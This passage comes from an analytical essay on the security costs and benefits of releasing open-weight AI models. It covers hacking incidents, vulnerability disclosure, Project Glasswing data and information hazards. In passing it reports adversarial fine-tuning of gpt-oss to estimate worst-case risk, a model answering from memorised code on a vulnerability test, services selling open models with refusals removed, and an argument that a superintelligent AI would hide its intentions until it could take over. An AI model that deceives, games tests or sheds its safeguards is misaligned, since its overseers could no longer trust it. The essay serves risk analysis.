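2. Estimate how much of that harm people can already do without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some steps, so those studies could not establish whether open models made things worse. They found little evidence that open models added risk by automating the search for software flaws, and they expected defenders to benefit from the same models. But they were writing about models such as Meta's Llama 2, which, unlike GLM-5.3, could not build a working attack on a browser. Their conclusion about hacking is therefore out of date, but the steps are still useful.

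Defenders also have other tools, so the net harm from a release is

(A₁ − A₀) − (D₁ − D₀),

where *A* is the harm attackers do, *D* is the harm defenders prevent, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the published weights. A bank that already has Claude Mythos 5.2 gains little from GLM-5.3, so for that bank D₁ is close to D₀. As in Commey's analysis, a release matters most to people who have no substitute. Much therefore depends on how defenders without vetted access compare with criminals who cannot hire good hackers, and nobody has measured either group well.

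OpenAI's study of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 measured only how much the model could help attackers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe trying to make the model as dangerous as they could. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for completing tasks related to creating a biological threat. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

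Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both subjects. Gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but not by enough to stop OpenAI from releasing it. The study does not estimate how much gpt-oss would help vaccine researchers or security teams, so it does not show whether the release would do more good than harm.

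### An investigation that closed models refused

The clearest case of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Axios reported that American frontier models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and code, which a filter can easily misclassify as a request to attack somebody.

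A defender who runs an open-weight model can also keep evidence of an attack on their own computers. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. If it had relied on ChatGPT, it would have sent the evidence to the company responsible.

*When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats the episode as a clear example of open models making defence easier. It is a good example, but Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to run a very large model at short notice, which most victims of hacking lack. A closed model with fewer refusals could also have worked if Hugging Face had obtained approval to use it before the emergency.

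Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3 in August. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them. Critics replied that safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. In a post that Axios quoted, Z.ai wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers.

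If the figure is right, these models are useful for defence. But Z.ai announced it while GLM-5.3's weights were still private. A developer can search other people's software with a private model and report what it finds, so the count is only weak evidence of a benefit from publishing that model.

OpenAI has done this on a larger scale. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how the company used its specialised hacking model to search Linux for flaws that let someone with limited access take full control of a computer. In one run, the system confirmed 948 such flaws and wrote a patch for each, for $1.2 million in total, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. Volunteers could rarely pay for such a search, but they benefit if somebody else does.

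It is also unclear how well open models would find flaws in code they have never seen. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and gave the programs to GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model drew on its memory of the code in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. Remembering the code helps the model notice a recent change, but it wouldn't help attackers or defenders find a flaw that has been in a program for years, because the remembered version has the flaw too.

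Joshua Saxe, formerly of Meta, thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, partly because they can use it to fix many flaws (ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*). But in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he is much more worried about published weights. He argues that most criminal groups have no single bottleneck, such as finding flaws. A privately run model could help them with many tasks at once, and one person could manage a team of hacking agents that break into a network and spread through it. These views are compatible because many of the defensive gains have come from closed models whose developers can still block criminals.

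### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates open models, argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026) that people were exaggerating the danger of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview. He guessed that running one would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $10,000 a day, which meant far fewer people could use it than could download it. He also welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models as a good balance between safety and openness. But he accepted that hacking ability might turn out to be a red line beyond which publishing weights became morally doubtful.

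Both of his reassurances soon looked weaker. Z.ai published a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview in under five months, and attackers can rent the hardware to run it. They may not even need to set up the model. By late October, at least two companies were selling access to open models with the refusals removed, according to links in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026).

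On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought hacking would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. He described the warnings about open weights as a testable prediction, and he expected it to be proved wrong.

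A rush of severe software flaws followed two weeks later, and people began to call it "Black October". On 30 October Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and that he was not a security expert. He had collected the warnings he was arguing against, including a podcast host's claim in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic's statement that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert still thought some of the language was exaggerated, but he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make.

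He also explained why a flaw does not immediately lead to disaster. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal with the same page would still have to get people to visit it, find something valuable in their files and avoid being caught. This is a fair reason to expect less damage than benchmark scores suggest, although AI agents can also help with those later steps.

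### The flaws of Black October

The most alarming disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. An attacker could use them to run commands on a website's server. Human auditors had reported one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers could not agree on a fix that would not break other software, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a serious attack (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

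AI changed that. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and other teams found them independently. The foundation made a fix its top priority and planned to release it in October, along with details of the flaws. Rumours spread two days before the release. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and another company, Chainguard, distributed software containing the fix hours early. The foundation released the patches on 21 October, a day ahead of schedule, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

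The models that found these flaws were closed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* confirms that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's defensive programme. The security company Wiz found both flaws separately using Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Silcock, 2026, *Is this the new cyber normal?*). OpenAI presents the episode as a success for defenders because AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). PHP2Shell is therefore poor evidence that open weights caused Black October.

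Published weights may matter more after a flaw is fixed, because anyone can compare the program's old and new code. Silcock describes how AI agents quickly find the change that looks like a security fix, infer what the flaw was and build an attack on computers that have not been updated. He suggests that once a patch is announced, everyone should assume that a working attack is in circulation. An attacker does not need the best model, because the patch shows where to look. An open model a few months behind may be good enough, and it has no developer watching for misuse.

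The wave also included a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in GitLab, which many companies use to store and test their code. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected versions going back 12 years and could let someone without an account run commands on a company's own GitLab server. Each flaw that developers learn about and fix leaves one fewer for attackers to find, even though a rise in disclosures looks bad in the news. The harm depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the owners of affected computers install the fix.

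### Which models the attackers used

CrowdStrike has published the strongest evidence of an open-weight model being used in a large attack. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) links a group that the company associates with China to ARTEX, DeepSeek and a second commercial language model. ARTEX is open-source software that coordinates several AI agents and is intended for testing an organisation's security with permission. *200 Targets, 11 Days* (2026), by Ghosts in the Machine, adds that the attackers relied mostly on DeepSeek and that CrowdStrike could not identify the second model.

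The group targeted more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike confirmed nine break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East among the victims. One control server directed attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The success rate was below 5%, but a failed attempt takes an attacker little effort when agents do the work.

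This case doesn't establish that publishing DeepSeek's weights made the campaign possible. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service. If the attackers used that service, they could have run the same campaign even if the weights had been private, unless DeepSeek had stopped them.

Microsoft found similar attacks by a group it calls Storm-0940. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group had broken into government, defence, energy and other organisations, including the software company ConnectWise, since September. In several cases the group went from choosing a target to holding high-level access in under three hours, although most of its attempts failed. Storm-0940 also used ARTEX, but anyone can obtain it, so this doesn't show that the same people ran both campaigns.

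Attackers also exploited PHP2Shell. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls after attacking targets in four countries. CrowdStrike had predicted on 23 October that practical obstacles would probably limit immediate, widespread attacks.

| Event | Models or software that investigators have named | Were the model's weights public? |
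|---|---|---|
| Calif finds the PHP flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| Wiz finds the PHP flaws | Gemini 4 Argon | No |
| OpenAI finds 948 flaws in Linux | OpenAI's hacking model | No |
| Attacks on more than 200 organisations | Mostly DeepSeek, plus a second model, run through ARTEX | Yes for DeepSeek; unknown for the second |
| ConnectWise and related attacks | ARTEX | ARTEX is not a model and can run on several |

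Defenders usually announce which model they used, and its developer welcomes the publicity, but attackers have strong reasons not to disclose theirs. A victim's records show commands and network traffic, which may not reveal which model was used or even whether an AI was involved. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* examined activity from the ConnectWise attack and found prewritten scripts with a person directing them. This was consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent, but a skilled human team might leave similar traces.

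Known cases probably also understate the part that open-weight models play in attacks. If a hacker uses Claude or ChatGPT, the company that runs the service may notice and publish a report, but a hacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no such record with its developer. CrowdStrike could recover the agents' written exchanges only because the attackers sometimes left their control server exposed.

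This weakens Lambert's argument from the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance that somebody had used the model in a serious attack by 6 October, and that investigators would publicly name the model in only one in ten such attacks. The absence of a report would then lower that chance only to about 47%. The absence of a report would be better evidence against a catastrophe, because people notice when hospitals or power stations stop working, whichever model the attackers used.

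### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can't wait for biological attacks to learn how much a model helps, so they have to test it safely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test with real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models.

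Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

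The result is somewhat reassuring about amateurs, since few became competent virologists with help from models that did very well on written biology tests. Laboratory work requires manual skill, and a chatbot can't easily detect a beginner's mistakes. The result also supports Amodei's call for evidence over assumption, though written tests alone would have been misleading here.

But the trial could have missed a large effect, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in four. The participants were also beginners. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might gain much more from a model, and a few such people could do more harm than thousands of amateurs.

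Open-weight models have since overtaken the closed mid-2025 models used in the trial, so anyone can now download a better assistant than the participants had. The trial also didn't measure any benefit to defenders, such as faster work on vaccines.

### Fixing software and stopping a pandemic

Developers can send a software fix to millions of computers within a day, without manufacturing anything. Writing the fix can take longer. PHP's developers needed ten weeks after Calif's report to fix a flaw that had already been known in outline for two years.

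Many computers also never receive a patch. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might stay unpatched, partly because PHP's developers no longer update versions older than 8.2. If half of 100 vulnerable servers are never updated and the other half are updated after two weeks on average, then over a year the neglected servers are exposed for 600 server-months and the others for only 25. Halving the time it takes to update the second group would cut the total by 2%. Updating ten of the neglected servers within two weeks would cut it by 18%. Better models help defenders find flaws, but most of the exposure after that may come from old systems that nobody maintains.

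Even so, the owner of a neglected server can usually update it, replace it or disconnect it once they know about the danger. People can't protect themselves from a new virus so easily. Governments spent heavily to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, but the first ones still weren't authorised until about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. At the end of 2021, nearly two years after the genome was published, about half of the world's people had not had a full course.

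An AI model might speed up vaccine design, which was already one of the quicker stages, but it would do less to speed up clinical trials, factory construction or delivery to remote villages. The laboratory trial suggests that practical difficulties still hold back amateur attackers too. If later models, or robots working with them, remove those difficulties, attackers could become faster while defenders still wait for trials and factories. Amodei's doubt about equal access is therefore more convincing for biology than for hacking.

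Dangerous biology is easier to filter out of training data than hacking ability, so a developer can often avoid the biological danger, which defenders would take years to counter. For hacking, the balance between attackers and defenders depends more on how many flaws defenders fix before the release.

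## Does knowing about a danger help to reduce it?

Defenders can fix software before a dangerous model spreads only if somebody tells them about the flaws, or at least that such a model is coming. But a warning reduces harm only if several things go right:

1. Somebody who could help learns of the danger.
2. They believe it.
3. A remedy exists.
4. They have a good enough reason to use it.
5. They finish in time.

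If a warning works only when five independent steps all succeed, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, the warning works about 33% of the time. People who want to cause harm may also hear it. At those odds, a warning is worth giving only if the harm it prevents when it works is more than three times the harm it adds by helping attackers.

### Warnings that give attackers ideas

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is dangerous data because someone could use it directly. The idea of a fission bomb was dangerous even without a blueprint because capable physicists could work out the details. Drawing attention to a dangerous possibility creates an attention hazard, even if the possibility is already public. An attacker has to search for effective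 methods among countless ways to do harm, and public worry about one of them shortens the search.

The best-known example is an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. A Wall Street Journal reporter found it on a computer bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled the city in 2001. Zawahiri wrote that he and his colleagues had noticed the power of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda later set up a laboratory near Kandahar to try to grow anthrax but never managed to use it as a weapon.

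The memo shows that attention hazards are real, but one memo is weak evidence of how often they matter. Al-Qaeda might have had the idea anyway, since a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground had made news worldwide in 1995. The same Western warnings also helped persuade governments to spend money on defence. Zawahiri was drawn to the claim that such weapons were easy to make, and officials could have argued for vaccines without repeating that claim in public. Dario Amodei's July 2026 statement on open weights has a similar problem, because he mentions in it that a virus weapon might need only widely available materials, though by then few people planning such an attack would have needed him to point this out.

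Silence can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. Flyorov drew that conclusion when papers on uranium disappeared. Bostrom's own example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom lists the ways information can do harm but does not try to weigh them against its benefits.

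### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh how much disclosing knowledge helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could use it. They ask the same two questions about defenders, as well as whether a good fix exists, how many people would work on it, and how easily it would spread.

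Publication most helps attackers of intermediate skill, who fall in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The most skilled would discover the knowledge themselves, and the least skilled can't apply it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mainly helps people who could almost have reached it themselves. Ready-made code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

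The answers to the defenders' questions vary a lot between subjects:

| Published knowledge | Is there a fix? | How does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, often within weeks | Quickly, through automatic updates |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only replacing the master-key system | Slowly, one building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes; HIV still has no vaccine | Slowly, through vaccination |
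| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | – |

In 2003, a security researcher published the master-key method. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the custom of his field, where people normally disclose flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed that custom too readily. For instance, Aaron Gokaslan, a Brown University student, argued that OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 for too long, since security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. But a month makes sense only if the developer can repair the program in that time. When criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a software update can't fix.

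Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will often help misuse more than it helps prevent it, and that this happens more often than with publishing software flaws. They had text and voice generators in mind. Many of the dangers of 2026 are software flaws that AI can find, and the older custom of disclosing flaws suits these better. Even so, telling a program's developers about a flaw is very different from publishing the model that found it, because the developers can fix that flaw but people can keep using the model to find others.

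They also reject one form of the "built anyway" argument. They argue that a researcher who expects somebody else to publish the same result soon should ignore that expectation and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule where researchers influence one another, as they did after GPT-2. It is harder to defend when a developer knows that a rival will publish next month whatever the developer does, because withholding would give up the benefits of release in return for a month's delay.

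### Disclosure and patching

Software companies have long argued over how much to say about flaws. If a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company can ignore it, since customers won't know. Publishing the flaw gives the company a reason to fix it but also reveals it to attackers.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues measured the first effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a company would otherwise have taken ten months on average, disclosure would cut that to about four.

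In a 2006 paper, Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar studied attackers by using "honeypots", computers left exposed to record attacks. Flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws. When a company patched a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Disclosure therefore led to both faster repairs and more attacks, and customers who installed patches promptly got most of the benefit.

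The usual compromise is to tell the developer about a flaw first and the public later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the common convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. This works only if attackers don't find the flaw during the wait. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source projects make their repairs in public, so they may reveal those clues before most users have the new version. Madhavapeddy recommends patching and releasing faster, since a longer wait would give the agents more time.

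### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview is the largest test so far of whether a warning leads to repairs. It began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, and by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June.

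Nobody outside the programme can say how many of those 10,000 the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing it. Some partners did report results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

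The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 flaws that it rated high or critical, and the projects' maintainers had patched 75. In late August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's count of patches in early September as 421, now across all severities. Anthropic's models had by then proposed 26,153 possible flaws, so maintainers had fixed about 1.6% of them when the head start ended.

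That percentage exaggerates the failure, because many of the proposed flaws may be minor, duplicates or not real. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains breaks down the total for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Proposed by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
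| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. They had fixed 208 in the previous eight weeks, and at that rate fixing the rest would take more than three years. Later that month, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos Preview's successor on three simulated networks.

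Garrity's harsher account for the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), puts the number of fixes at 217, with only 15 added in two months. Cornelißen traced the difference to Anthropic's records, in which 217 entries are marked "fixed" in a public ledger but maintainers have released patches for 629. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck has also counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Anthropic sells the model that found these, so both have something to gain.

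Garrity's other criticisms are stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found only one minor flaw among them. If warnings are often exaggerated, maintainers have good reason to take the next one less seriously.

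VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. The low number may equally be a sign that the programme worked, since maintainers usually had a patch ready before anyone announced the flaw. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found without Glasswing.

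### Why repairs were slow

Anthropic and its critics agree that fixing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. People have to check each report, write a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

Most of these people are volunteers. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October, except for watching for emergencies, so that they could rest. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that there were no emergencies, but September was still the foundation's busiest month for publishing flaws. Curl now asks people to post less serious flaws publicly instead of reporting them privately, because its maintainers can't keep up with the reports.

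Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used the ordinary Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies had paid staff and didn't have to persuade a stranger to accept the fix. Open-source projects were usually warned about flaws that could usually be fixed, but too few people had time to fix them. Paying more maintainers might prevent more harm than giving them another model that finds flaws.

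In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters that is calculated from the details but doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company hasn't changed them. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious, and the dates beside it come from Anthropic's own records.

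### A warning without the details

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic could explain both attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because they put no system in use at risk.

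The companies were far more secretive in December. In a joint statement on the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms affected, and they are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

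For this danger, a warning without details may be enough. NIST, the US standards agency, has already published post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say these standards use different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. An organisation can therefore protect itself by switching to them, without learning what is wrong with its current system. An ordinary software flaw is different, because a maintainer can't repair it without knowing where it is.

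It is harder for outsiders to judge how urgent the warning is, because in December the public got neither attack code nor a formal proof. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in July on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) how outsiders can check a claimed attack. If the attack breaks a system completely, its discoverer can share the code so that anyone can confirm it recovers the secret keys. A subtler improvement may need a formal proof, and experts still have to check that the proof addresses the right question.

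The public had to rely on the companies and the government for information, and official notices differed in tone. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true, because a state secret may need protection for decades, while a card payment needs it only briefly. But neither statement is much help to a hospital deciding whether to replace its systems this year, and Bitcoin owners don't know whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that protect their money.

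Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch to new cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Other organisations may take longer. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of messages, switching will not protect messages that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt later. The timing is still fairly lucky. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Green's view that AI was getting good at breaking cryptography at the best possible moment, because the move to new standards was already under way. Green added that this would not hold if AI could break the new methods too.

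Other governments and laboratories also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The companies seem to have accepted this risk because they expect others to find it anyway. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is the "built anyway" argument, but the companies use it to justify an early warning and still keep the methods to themselves.

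### Waiting for the first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander doubts that warnings about open weights will achieve much before something goes wrong. He argues that the public hates preparing for threats but loves reacting to them, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face incident. Because campaigners have limited influence, he thinks they should focus on dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

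He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a danger, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doesn't think criminal hacking is one, because if open models lead to billions of dollars of damage, governments will restrict them long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most past attackers were incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks he looked at is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and frighten governments into acting.

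Events that autumn partly fit his view. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They wanted hospitals, water plants and other critical services to prepare within months. When the flaws of "Black October" became public eight weeks later, many organisations were still unprepared and took their websites offline.

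Alexander recognises that his argument about bioterrorism could fail if attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. Going from twice to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. If one doubling takes three months, that is 27 months. If somebody attempts an attack once every two years on average, and attempts are independent, the chance that nobody tries during those 27 months is

e^(−0.5 × 2.25) ≈ 32%.

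In that case the first attack would come without a smaller one to warn people. With four attempts a year, the chance would fall to about 0.01%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks hacking would get people's attention in any case. But a government frightened by hacking might respond with rules about hacking, which would do little to limit the help AI gives with biology.

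A bigger weakness in his argument is that nobody can recall published weights. A ban after the first attack would stop new legal releases in the countries that adopted it, but the model used in the attack would stay in circulation. Reacting late works for aircraft security because airports can change their rules overnight. For open weights, it works only if the models already published by then are too weak to cause the next, larger disaster.

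A government also has to know which danger to respond to. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the models that found October's most alarming flaws were closed. After a large attack, officials might ban open weights when the attacker had used stolen access to a closed model, or make the opposite mistake.

People do sometimes prepare before a disaster. The biologists at Asilomar accepted limits before anyone had fallen ill. NIST began its search for post-quantum standards in 2016, when nobody had a quantum computer that could break the existing ones. It published the first in 2024. If it had waited for a disaster, no remedy would have been ready when the warning came in December 2026. This preparation was slow and technical, few people opposed it, and organisations could put off most of the cost. Restricting open-weight models, however, has powerful opponents and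 immediate costs, so Alexander may be right that warnings alone won't bring it about.

### Whether knowledge restrains builders

The people who build frontier models know the most about them, so if awareness were enough, they should be the most careful. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. They worried that AI was speeding up AI research while companies competed hard, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

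Meanwhile, the signatories' companies were doing more of the work that worried them. Willison notes that Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with Claude Code, its programming tool, and that OpenAI had used its Sol model to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. The signatories may still have been sincere. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, but if only one slows down, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Learning more about the danger may make both want an agreement more, but it doesn't make slowing down alone more attractive. This explains why people who run such companies would ask a government to act.

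This position has drawn criticism. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to advance faster.

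The accusation of inconsistency accurately describes what Anthropic does, but it doesn't show that the world would be safer if Anthropic alone stopped. That depends on how quickly rivals would take its place and how careful they would be. A weakness of Anthropic's defence is that almost any leading company could use it. If each company keeps building because the others will, their warnings don't slow any of them down.

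Bostrom suggests that a country leading in military research might slow down out of self-interest, because secrets may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower grows. Racing ahead may then bring both sides to more dangerous weapons sooner without extending the country's lead. The same could be true of AI if followers learn from the leader's published results or train on its outputs. But a company can safely slow down for this reason only if its lead is secure, and OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks.

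Knowing about a danger has restrained developers in narrower cases. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI halted some of its work on Astra after finding that it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability. In both cases the company had test results for a particular model and could act on them without stopping development altogether. Staff who learn that a specific model can break into browsers know what to restrict, but they can't work out which experiment to cancel from a general warning about self-improving AI.

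### What secrecy takes away

All these responses begin with somebody learning of the danger. Secrecy keeps most defenders from learning of it, but not necessarily attackers, who may have a similar model or may have stolen the information. A bank that doesn't know a model can forge security certificates will keep trusting them. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use, that allowed such forgery, and wolfSSL's developers could fix it because Anthropic told them.

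Even Anthropic's programme leaves many people uninformed. By early November, outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers after the firms' review. Some of these are duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the rest faster. Until it reports them, maintainers can't fix the flaws and users can't decide to switch to other software.

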